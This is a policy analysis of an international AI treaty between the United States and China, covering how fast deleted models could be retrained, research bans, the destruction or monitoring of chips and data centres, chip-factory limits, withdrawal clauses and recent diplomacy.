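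Davidson doubts that the second effect is large, because AI companies probably compare new methods with those from a year or less earlier, when training runs were only a few times smaller. In another invented example, holding the size of the run fixed reduces a yearly gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Researchers might also adapt to a lasting limit by looking for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have favoured methods suited to large runs because computation kept growing.

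Better data can also cut the cost of small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated the gain from data at no more than threefold, though they considered that figure highly uncertain.

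The two studies used different measures of success, so they do not directly contradict each other. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm. But if their result holds even partly for larger models, much of the saving is available to anyone who can download a public data collection.

### OpenAI's figures for 2026

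All these estimates use data from 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the *pretraining loss* of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

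That does not mean *a* is now seven times higher, because loss falls both when a developer uses more computation and when its methods improve, and a curve of loss over time does not separate the two. The timing may also exaggerate the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and extra computation took effect almost at once. If gw is right, some of the acceleration came from this backlog and will not last.

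The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. If the acceleration lasts and comes mainly from better methods, the estimates of *a* from 2023 to 2025 are too low for the years ahead.

### Post-training and private data

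Pretraining loss also does not measure gains from post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

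This supports one objection to the formula, that computation may not be the hardest part of a modern model to recreate. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and do not publish most of it. Nobody can reliably estimate how fast post-training is getting cheaper, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use for it.

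Some pretraining methods are private too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Improvements that all developers shared accounted for only a 7.5-fold gain over the period the paper studied.

Secrecy is a much greater obstacle for a country trying to copy someone else's deleted model than for the country that deleted it, which still has its own data, code and staff. A treaty is meant to guard against that country changing its mind, so the formula may be a fair guide in the case that matters most. Private data would give more protection if the treaty required developers to destroy it and inspectors could confirm that they had.

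### Whether an old model still matters

Another objection is that recreating an old model achieves little once better ones exist. If a treaty requires one model to be deleted but lets research and training continue, a state that leaves three years later has no reason to rebuild it. At *a* = 3, with as much computation as the original run used, the state could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much at the time of deletion, so the deletion would hardly slow it down.

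The objection is weaker if the treaty also stops anyone from training better models. The deleted model could then be close to the best in the world, and whoever recreated it first would gain an advantage. The objection is also weaker for dangers that do not depend on what rivals have. If a model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, a cheap copy would still be dangerous after more capable models appeared, unless governments had improved their defences in the meantime.

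The formula gives the cost of retraining, but the argument for front-loading depends mainly on how long retraining takes. A government that still had its chips, data and staff could pay the full price and start at once. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. If other governments noticed on the first day but took 12 months to respond effectively, their response would come at least eight months after the training had finished.

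Cheaper training would be easier to keep secret. A run that needs thousands of chips is hard to hide, but a run on 16 chips could take place in an ordinary office. Falling costs therefore make violations slower to detect, and they let smaller states and private groups attempt training runs that only a few governments and companies could once afford. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

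### Restricting research

A treaty could slow the fall in costs by limiting chip production, which lowers *h*, or AI research, which lowers *a*. The MIRI draft would ban research that makes the treaty harder to verify or brings developers closer to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks.

Without such a restriction, the draft's limits on training would lose their effect. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 400 times the computation at which the draft starts requiring approval and monitoring. The table shows how long it would be before anyone could train an equally capable model below that threshold without telling inspectors.

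| Yearly gain in efficiency (*a*) | Years until an equal model needs less than 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 |
| 3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2 |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors might have little warning of a similar discovery during a treaty.

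Limiting training alone could even encourage research into efficiency. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this problem in its response to Pachocki, who wants AI companies to agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods or put more effort into reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

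Scher and colleagues think a research ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors could also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

Small experiments would be much harder to catch. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which monitoring would start. A single H100 could do that much computation in about three hours at top speed. A ban on large runs would still slow this research, because many methods that look promising in small experiments fail in large ones. But interviews with human researchers would reveal less as AI systems took over more of the work. Patel and Han cite an argument that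 finding better data is well suited to automation, because an AI system could train small models on different data and compare the results.

The ban could do considerable harm to science. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. They would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars, and hope to do negligible damage outside AI. That hope may be optimistic, because specialised systems often borrow methods from general ones. Biologists, for example, use transformers to predict the shapes of proteins.

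A research ban is a continuing obligation, so a state that left the treaty could resume the research at once. It would still have to make the discoveries it had missed, unless someone had made them in secret. If the ban held *a* to 1.2 for ten years, recreating a deleted model at the end would take about a sixth of the original computation. If *a* were 3 for those ten years, it would take about 1/59,000 of the original computation.

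## Destroying AI chips, closing data centres or changing their use

A developer that has deleted a model can train it again if it still has its AI chips. A treaty could prevent this by targeting the chips, the data centres that house them or the factories that make them. Chips suit such a treaty better than model weights do, because nobody can copy a chip. But factories make new chips so fast that destroying today's stock would achieve little unless the treaty also limited production.

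### Six steps, from easiest to hardest to reverse

The table ranks six physical steps by reconstitution time. The times for the first three are rough guesses.

| Step | What remains | How inspectors could check | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Everything | Cameras, visits and power readings | Hours or days |
| Moving chips into custody | The chips, and an empty site with power | Serial numbers and seals | Weeks, if the owner gets the chips back |
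| Giving a site other work | Building, power and cooling, and perhaps the chips | Visits to examine chips, cables and computing jobs | Weeks if the chips stay, months if the owner needs new ones |
| Destroying chips | Sites and chip factories | Witnesses, serial numbers and certificates | About nine months to replace the whole world's stock |
| Dismantling power and cooling | Chips, building and chip factories | Satellites | One to four years, but far less if the chips can move |
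| Closing chip factories | Existing chips, designs and engineers | Visits to a small number of plants | Perhaps a decade or more, if the existing chips go too |

How easily a state could recover chips placed in custody depends heavily on where they are. If they are in a sealed warehouse in the owner's country, its government can break the seals, as Iran could with its stored centrifuges. If they are abroad, the owner needs the host's consent to get them back, much as Iran would have needed Russia's consent to recover the uranium it shipped there.

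### Buildings and power

Dismantling the power supply ranks above destroying the chips because electrical equipment can take longer to replace. In most of the United States, builders need 18 to 24 months to put up the shell of a data centre but wait an average of four years for power, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). The largest projects can go faster. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to the property news site GlobeSt (2026).

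Transformers and cables are a large part of the problem. Buyers wait two to three years for cables and up to four years for large power transformers, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey cited in Industrial News' *Increasing infrastructure needs impacting transmission grid development*. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development* reports that these waits have almost doubled since 2021.

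Transformers look like good candidates for early destruction because a crew could wreck one in a day, and they are also easy to monitor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images, although buildings often cover the substations in China.

But power transformers are not specific to AI. A government that wanted its AI capacity back could take one from a steelworks, or move the chips to another building with power. It would probably have plenty of other sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which leaves more than half elsewhere. Dismantling one site's power supply therefore delays a state for years only if it has no other site with power for its chips.

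If a treaty removes only the chips, the owner can refit the site fairly quickly. Epoch AI assumes that builders typically take 150 days after finishing the roof to fit out the interior, install the racks of computers and connect the network. A site that had already operated would need less of this work, unless the replacement chips required different power or cooling.

### The MIRI draft's rules for chips

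The MIRI draft treaty would keep most chips and monitor them. Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger groups of chips into declared sites and register them, with serial numbers where available. The country would then update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice to an inspection body created by the treaty and get its approval.

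Scher and colleagues also wrote rules for chips that leave service. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision and by an approved method, and would have to submit a destruction certificate. Broken and surplus chips would still count as working until the inspection body certified their destruction. Nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission.

These rules would prevent a repeat of what happened near Aleppo, where a scrapyard destroyed gas cylinders before inspectors could examine them. They would also stop an owner from reporting working chips as broken and then hiding them. Such reports would be plausible because AI chips often produce errors, though they rarely fail permanently. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors in 855 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. For most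 types of error, the remedy was to reset the chip or restart the machine. Only six of 848 chips had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

Inspectors could look for missing chips by comparing the number made with the number registered or destroyed. This resembles the uranium-235 balance in South Africa and has the same weakness, because even a small percentage error in a large total can hide a dangerous amount. In January 2026 the world had computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An error of 1 per cent would be 150,000 H100s, enough for a very large data centre.

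Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100 chips, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

They concede that keeping chips may make breakout time too short. They write that rebuilding might take "a decade or more" if the treaty removed existing chips and the industry that supplies them. They still prefer monitoring because it would let people keep using existing AI services, and because they think inspectors can track chips well enough. They do not think the extra breakout time clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips.

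That is a reasonable choice if the treaty lasts, but it protects much less against a state that leaves, because the state would have working chips on the day it expelled the inspectors. Other governments would then have to sanction it, attack the sites or disable the chips remotely.

### How quickly factories replace destroyed chips

Suppose the world's installed computing power doubles every *D* months. Factories must then make about as much computing power in the next *D* months as exists today. (Retired chips have only a small effect, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.) If a treaty destroyed every chip but left the factories alone, the world would have today's computing power back after about *D* months.

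Estimates of *D* range from about seven to nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 7.6 months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which implies a doubling time of 8.7 months.

Another estimate uses the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This measures new production rather than the existing stock, but if production keeps growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Sales growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown.

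The next table assumes that *D* is nine months and sets today's stock at 1. The delay is how much earlier the world would have reached the same computing power if nobody had destroyed any chips.

| Months after destruction | Stock if nobody had destroyed chips | Stock after destruction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 months |
| 18 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 months |
| 27 | 8 | 7 | 1.7 months |
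| 36 | 16 | 15 | 0.8 months |

The delay shrinks because the destroyed chips make up an ever smaller share of what the factories would have produced by then. If output stayed at its present level, replacing the stock would take about 13 months. Delivering and installing the new chips would take more time.

A state could train one dangerous model before the whole stock of chips had been replaced. At January's stock and a nine-month doubling time, the world's factories would make the equivalent of about 38,000 H100s a day, or 100,000 in less than three days. Running at top speed, 100,000 H100s could do as much computation in about 11 hours as was used to train DeepSeek-R1. A government that could claim the factories' output first could therefore start training again as soon as it had installed a few days' worth of chips, while a country that had to import its chips might get none.

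### How long chips last

AI chips can physically run for longer than the roughly five or six years over which the big cloud companies spread their cost. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who thinks their real economic life is much shorter than that. Google's cloud service retired its last P100s, an early Nvidia AI chip, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the later V100 after eight. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts that will keep chips from 2020 in use until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

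Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the 16-bit precision common in AI doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a five-year-old chip is about one-eleventh as fast as a new one.

A treaty that began by scrapping the oldest chips would therefore mostly destroy chips their owners were about to replace, and would remove very little computing power. If total installed computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than five years old provide less than 1 per cent of it, and those more than two years old about 15 per cent.

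If factories closed or researchers stopped improving chips, as the MIRI draft would require, old chips would keep their value because nobody could buy better ones. Most of today's computing power comes from chips less than two years old, so if they last seven to nine years, much of it would still be available five years after the last factory closed. A state could therefore still train large models for years if factories closed but its existing chips were not removed.

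### Destroying chips or giving them other work

Destroying the chips in a large data centre would waste a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computer hardware and $14 billion for the building, power equipment and everything else. An owner who destroyed the hardware but could fill the building with ordinary servers would save about a third of the investment. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, so at the same price the hardware would have cost roughly $300 billion. The United States spent about $42 billion destroying its chemical weapons, which had no civilian value.

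Owners would demand compensation. In the United States, the Constitution's Takings Clause allows the government to seize private property for public use if it pays the owner. But deciding on a fair price would be difficult. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what a company paid for a chip, what the company will earn from it, what a buyer would pay today and what equivalent computing power would cost.

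These values can be far apart. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After three years of a six-year life, its value in the company's accounts would be $20,000. At recent rental prices, however, it would earn about $36,000 after running costs over the next three years. The treaty would also change chip prices, because a ban on large training runs would reduce demand while mass destruction would make the remaining chips scarce. Governments could avoid part of the dispute by basing compensation on prices from before the negotiations became public.

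The strongest argument for keeping chips is that, besides training new models, they have many harmless uses, such as running existing AI services and scientific simulations. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could try to confine chips to permitted work by limiting the chips' calculation speed, repeating a sample of the declared computing jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly, or slowing the connections between chips. Slower connections would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections.

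Slow connections between chips might do little harm to many scientific users. On Delta, a university machine, about 70 per cent of jobs used a single chip and fewer than 3 per cent used more than four. But Delta is only one machine, and a few large jobs can account for much of the computation.

These limits have gaps even while inspectors are present. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues also admit that checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous work is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. They thought this mattered less in August 2025, because AI did not then seem able to speed up AI research substantially. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated, as Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents was doubling roughly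 every month.

Once inspectors left, the owner could easily reverse the limits by replacing slow cables with fast ones, probably within weeks, much as the United States could rewire a converted B-52H. Confining chips to civilian work is therefore a poor choice for a front-loaded step, as is the B-52H conversion. A better compromise might be to convert the buildings and destroy most of the chips, leaving enough for the permitted work. Owners would keep the part of a site that takes longest to replace, while a state that left the treaty would have to obtain new chips.

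### Are chip factories the bottleneck?

At some stages of AI chip production, a few companies or plants supply nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. These plants depend on *lithography machines*, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate production of *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that AI chips need.

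A treaty could make destroyed chips slower to replace by reducing the capacity of the factories that make them. If output stays constant, the replacement time is the destroyed stock divided by yearly production, which is about 13 months at present. If chips last eight years and factories can make only enough to replace worn-out ones, it would be eight years.

The MIRI draft would allow a cap on yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout after a state withdraws. But a state that left could run its factories at full speed again, unless the treaty had also made it scrap the machines it no longer needed.

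Destroying lithography machines would probably cause a longer delay than destroying anything else in a chip factory, but only if replacements were unavailable. The plants that make AI chips can also make processors for phones, so governments would want to keep some of them open. ASML might then stay in business to supply them, and a state that had left the treaty could try to buy, steal or seize new machines. The draft treaty would require unanimous approval from its governing council, initially the United States and China, for any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, but that rule would not bind a state after it left.

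The parts that limit chip production today may not be the ones that would delay rebuilding the most. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, among the current bottlenecks for data centres. Closing production lines for high-bandwidth memory would disrupt phone production less than closing processor plants. However, this memory is made by stacking fairly ordinary memory chips, so its makers would keep much of the equipment and skill needed to restart.

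Rivals would also find it hard to agree on which factories to close. Most of the important plants are in Taiwan, and American companies rely on them heavily, while China has its own smaller industry. According to Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. A treaty that closed only the leading factories could leave China ahead, but one that also closed the less advanced ones would require China to give up an industry it has built to escape American export controls.

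A converted factory would need monitoring for a long time. A chip plant that had switched to phone processors but kept its lithography machines could return to making AI chips far sooner than one that had scrapped them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would stop monitoring a chip factory once they were satisfied that its owner had properly closed or converted it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, giving inspectors access to converted factories for at least ten years.

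The estimate of a decade or more is therefore a judgement about an extreme case, in which the treaty removes the chips, the factories and their suppliers together. It also assumes that AI methods do not improve. If training became more efficient, a state would need far fewer chips and might be able to make them in an older factory that the treaty had left open.

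## Permanent steps in an agreement between AI rivals

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries agreed to destroy chips, they would have to decide how many each would destroy. They would also have to decide whether to destroy the chips at the start or, as the MIRI draft does, require a state to surrender them when it leaves.

### How unequal the two countries are

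Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls.

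Smuggling makes China's total AI computing power hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of that total. The evidence in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* includes sale contracts and photographs that journalists obtained.

A treaty would have to specify which country a chip belongs to. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that American companies build data centres abroad and that Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China.

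The gap in production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and if it had to rely on Chinese supplies alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

These figures say little about what the United States could make at home, because Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan.

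### Equal numbers, equal percentages or an equal ceiling

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Applying Epoch AI's figures for each country's share gives the United States about 12.3 million and China 1.7 million. Both totals have grown since, but the comparison depends mainly on the ratio between them. The figures below are in millions of H100s.

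| Rule | US destroys | China destroys | US keeps | China keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No destruction | 0 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Each destroys 1 million | 1 | 1 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 16 to 1 |
| Each destroys half | 6.15 | 0.85 | 6.15 | 0.85 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Each goes down to 1 million | 11.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Requiring each country to scrap the same number of chips would favour the United States, more than doubling its relative lead. An equal ceiling on the chips each may keep would favour China, since the United States would scrap about $198 billion of equipment and China about $12 billion. These figures assume roughly $17,500 per H100 equivalent, the price implied by the earlier estimate of $300 billion for the world's stock.

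Equal percentages may favour China if the treaty also freezes production. Without a treaty, the US-to-China ratio is likely to move from 7 to 1 towards the ratio of new production, about 26 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei. A freeze would keep China from falling further behind, so the United States might prefer to wait.

The American lead could also shrink before any chips are counted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic, so those exports alone would cut the American lead in this example to 2.6 to 1. Negotiators would need to fix a baseline date early, or each side would have a reason to stock up on chips before the count.

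Hidden chips would also make a percentage cut smaller than it appeared. If China's 1.7 million included 660,000 smuggled H100s that it did not declare, destroying half of the rest would remove only 31 per cent of its real total.

If the treaty collapsed, an equal ceiling would not keep the two sides equal for long. If each side received a year's output from its own leading chip designer at 2026 rates, the United States would have about 24 million chips and China 1.9 million, a ratio of 13 to 1. China would therefore want a limit on production as well, but that limit would end with the treaty.

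None of these cuts would stop either country from training a powerful model. A million H100s at top speed could repeat the computation used for DeepSeek-R1 in a little over an hour. If each country were limited to 1,000, the same computation would take about 46 days. But to reach that limit, both countries would have to destroy almost all their chips, and a hidden stock of even 10,000 would determine which was ahead.

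The United States might accept a larger cut if China offered something else in return, such as reliable supplies of rare earths, which the two governments are still arguing about. But China could stop those supplies after the United States had permanently given up its chips. Ukraine faced the same problem when it exchanged warheads for security assurances.

### Surrendering the chips at exit

The MIRI draft largely avoids the question of shares, because it lets countries keep most of their chips, subject to inspection. It requires a permanent step only from a state that leaves the agreement.

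Article XV of the draft lets a state leave under the usual "extraordinary events" clause but requires 12 months' notice, longer than any of the treaties compared earlier. During those months, the leaving state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must either hand over every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, to an approved custodian outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

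Article XV does the opposite of front-loading, because it requires permanent steps from a government that has decided to leave and will get nothing more from the treaty. The INF Treaty required its permanent steps while both governments still wanted the agreement and each was getting something in return. Article XV has the same weakness as the last step in a disarmament schedule, since the other side has no further step of its own to withhold if the departing government refuses.

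Whether a departing state would comply with a requirement to give up its chips depends on why it is leaving. A small country that finds the inspections too expensive might give them up to avoid trouble. A government that wants to build a more powerful model needs the chips to do it, so complying would defeat the purpose of leaving. A government that suspects its rival of cheating would have even less reason to give them up.

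The draft is weakest if the state that leaves is the United States or China. Its executive council starts with only those two members and acts by consensus. The council must approve the custodian for surrendered chips and any short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The articles on the council and withdrawal don't remove the vote of a member that has given notice, so that member could block both. Negotiators could fix this by suspending its vote.

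Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are "challenging" in practice. They cite North Korea, which sanctions did not stop. They also say it is hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work.

Their draft therefore relies on the threat of force. Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, including one that has left the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, states must try sanctions and other measures first. A state that attacks must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

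The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which it says may require pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers reject that reading unless an armed attack is imminent. The promise not to retaliate would also no longer bind the leaving state.

The threat to bomb data centres would be credible against a country with few allies and no nuclear weapons, but much less so between the United States and China, where an attack could start a nuclear war. The 2025 strikes on Iran, which the paper cites as a precedent, also left inspectors unable to say where Iran's uranium was. A determined state could expel the inspectors and then use the year's notice to disperse its chips.

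### Off-switches, licences and foreign sites

Scher and colleagues briefly suggest three stronger barriers that they left out of their draft. All three would let other countries disable a departing state's AI without its cooperation. The equipment has to be installed before any dispute, even though any destruction would come later.

| Option | What must be in place first | How it could fail | Added danger |
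|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual off-switches | A switch inside each large cluster that lets the rival shut it down permanently | The owner removes the switch or blocks its signal | A fault or a hacker destroys working chips |
| Licences | Locks built into new chips, which stop working unless several countries keep approving them | The owner breaks the locks or uses older chips | A missed renewal shuts down hospitals or banks |
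| Sites in third countries | Data centres or other key equipment in a country willing to seize or destroy them | The owner keeps spare chips at home, or the host refuses to act | The site becomes a target in a war |

An off-switch has to be hard to block and hard to trigger by mistake. If it fires when it receives a signal, the owner can block it by disconnecting the cable, but if it fires whenever the signal stops, a network failure could wreck a data centre.

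A country could also threaten to use the switches in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. The United States would have about seven times as much computing power at risk as its rival. Retaliation might discourage such threats, since a country that has lost its chips can still switch off its rival's. But this protection disappears if one side secretly disables the switches in its own clusters first.

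Refusing to renew a licence does less damage than an off-switch, because the chips can work again once the parties renew it. The main difficulty is deciding how long each licence should last, since a state that leaves can keep running its chips until the current one expires. Thirty days would be far too long, because 100,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about 11 hours. But if licences lasted only a few hours, a short communications failure could stop ordinary AI services across a country. Any party whose approval was essential could also threaten to withhold it to win a trade dispute.

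Licences would not affect the millions of chips already in use. Scher and colleagues similarly criticise plans that monitor only new chips, arguing that the danger comes from the number of chips left unmonitored, however small their share becomes. China and the United States would also have to inspect the locks in each other's chips, and both would worry about hidden ways around them. The authors say that methods for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage.

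Putting data centres in a third country would work much as Iran's export of uranium to Russia did, except that the owner could keep using the equipment over the internet. The host would have to be willing to seize a superpower's property. It could also demand money or political favours in return for not seizing it.

The American chip industry already has a version of this arrangement, because it depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims. China could therefore hurt American AI, but only through a blockade or war that would also damage China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A neutral host would be safer, but either country would need years to build enough data centres there to hold most of its chips.

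### What governments have agreed

By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November. The White House uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, according to CBS News. The two countries are also meant to use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

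The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. He also opposed strong rules on the technology. Three days earlier, the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

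Xi has been more willing to call for safeguards. He did so in September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and in November he again called for cooperation on safety, when Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This may reflect real concern, but China would also give up less under limits, since it has fewer chips.

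None of these announcements requires either country to delete a model, destroy a chip or limit a training run.

They are closer to the early part of a six-stage path that Scher and colleagues describe as a hypothetical scenario:

1. The two countries issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other every year where their data centres are and how large they are, and give notice of large training runs.
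3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. Countries build it under continued supervision.

The new incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two countries have not announced any exchange of data-centre locations. That exchange would be the most useful preparation for destroying chips, because negotiators need a count to set a percentage cut or confirm a ceiling. The path delays binding limits until the third and fourth stages and requires no destruction before the full agreement. This makes it easier to start, but a country that left during the first three stages would have given up only information.

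### Whether a deal is possible

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify a US-China agreement, because leading models need many chips and few companies make them. Inspectors could find most large chip clusters by combining sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblower reports. They say the obstacle is a lack of political will, because neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop developing AI.

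Daley doubts that better verification would be enough. AI worsens the trade-off between transparency and security because the tools that help inspectors spot cheating also help them infer secrets from the same data. Political opponents at home can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

A country that expects a lasting, decisive lead has no reason to help its rival monitor it. Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which both sides continue developing AI but declare large training runs to give each other some warning. Even this bargain depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent.

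The evidence on that assumption is mixed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States has far more computing power, so such a short lead suggests that American advantages in AI are hard to keep. But if China's chip shortage worsens, as the Council on Foreign Relations expects, American leaders may come to believe that they can stay ahead. They would then be less willing to accept monitoring, let alone destroy most of their chips. They might still agree if they came to see advanced AI as a danger to the United States even if Americans built it first.
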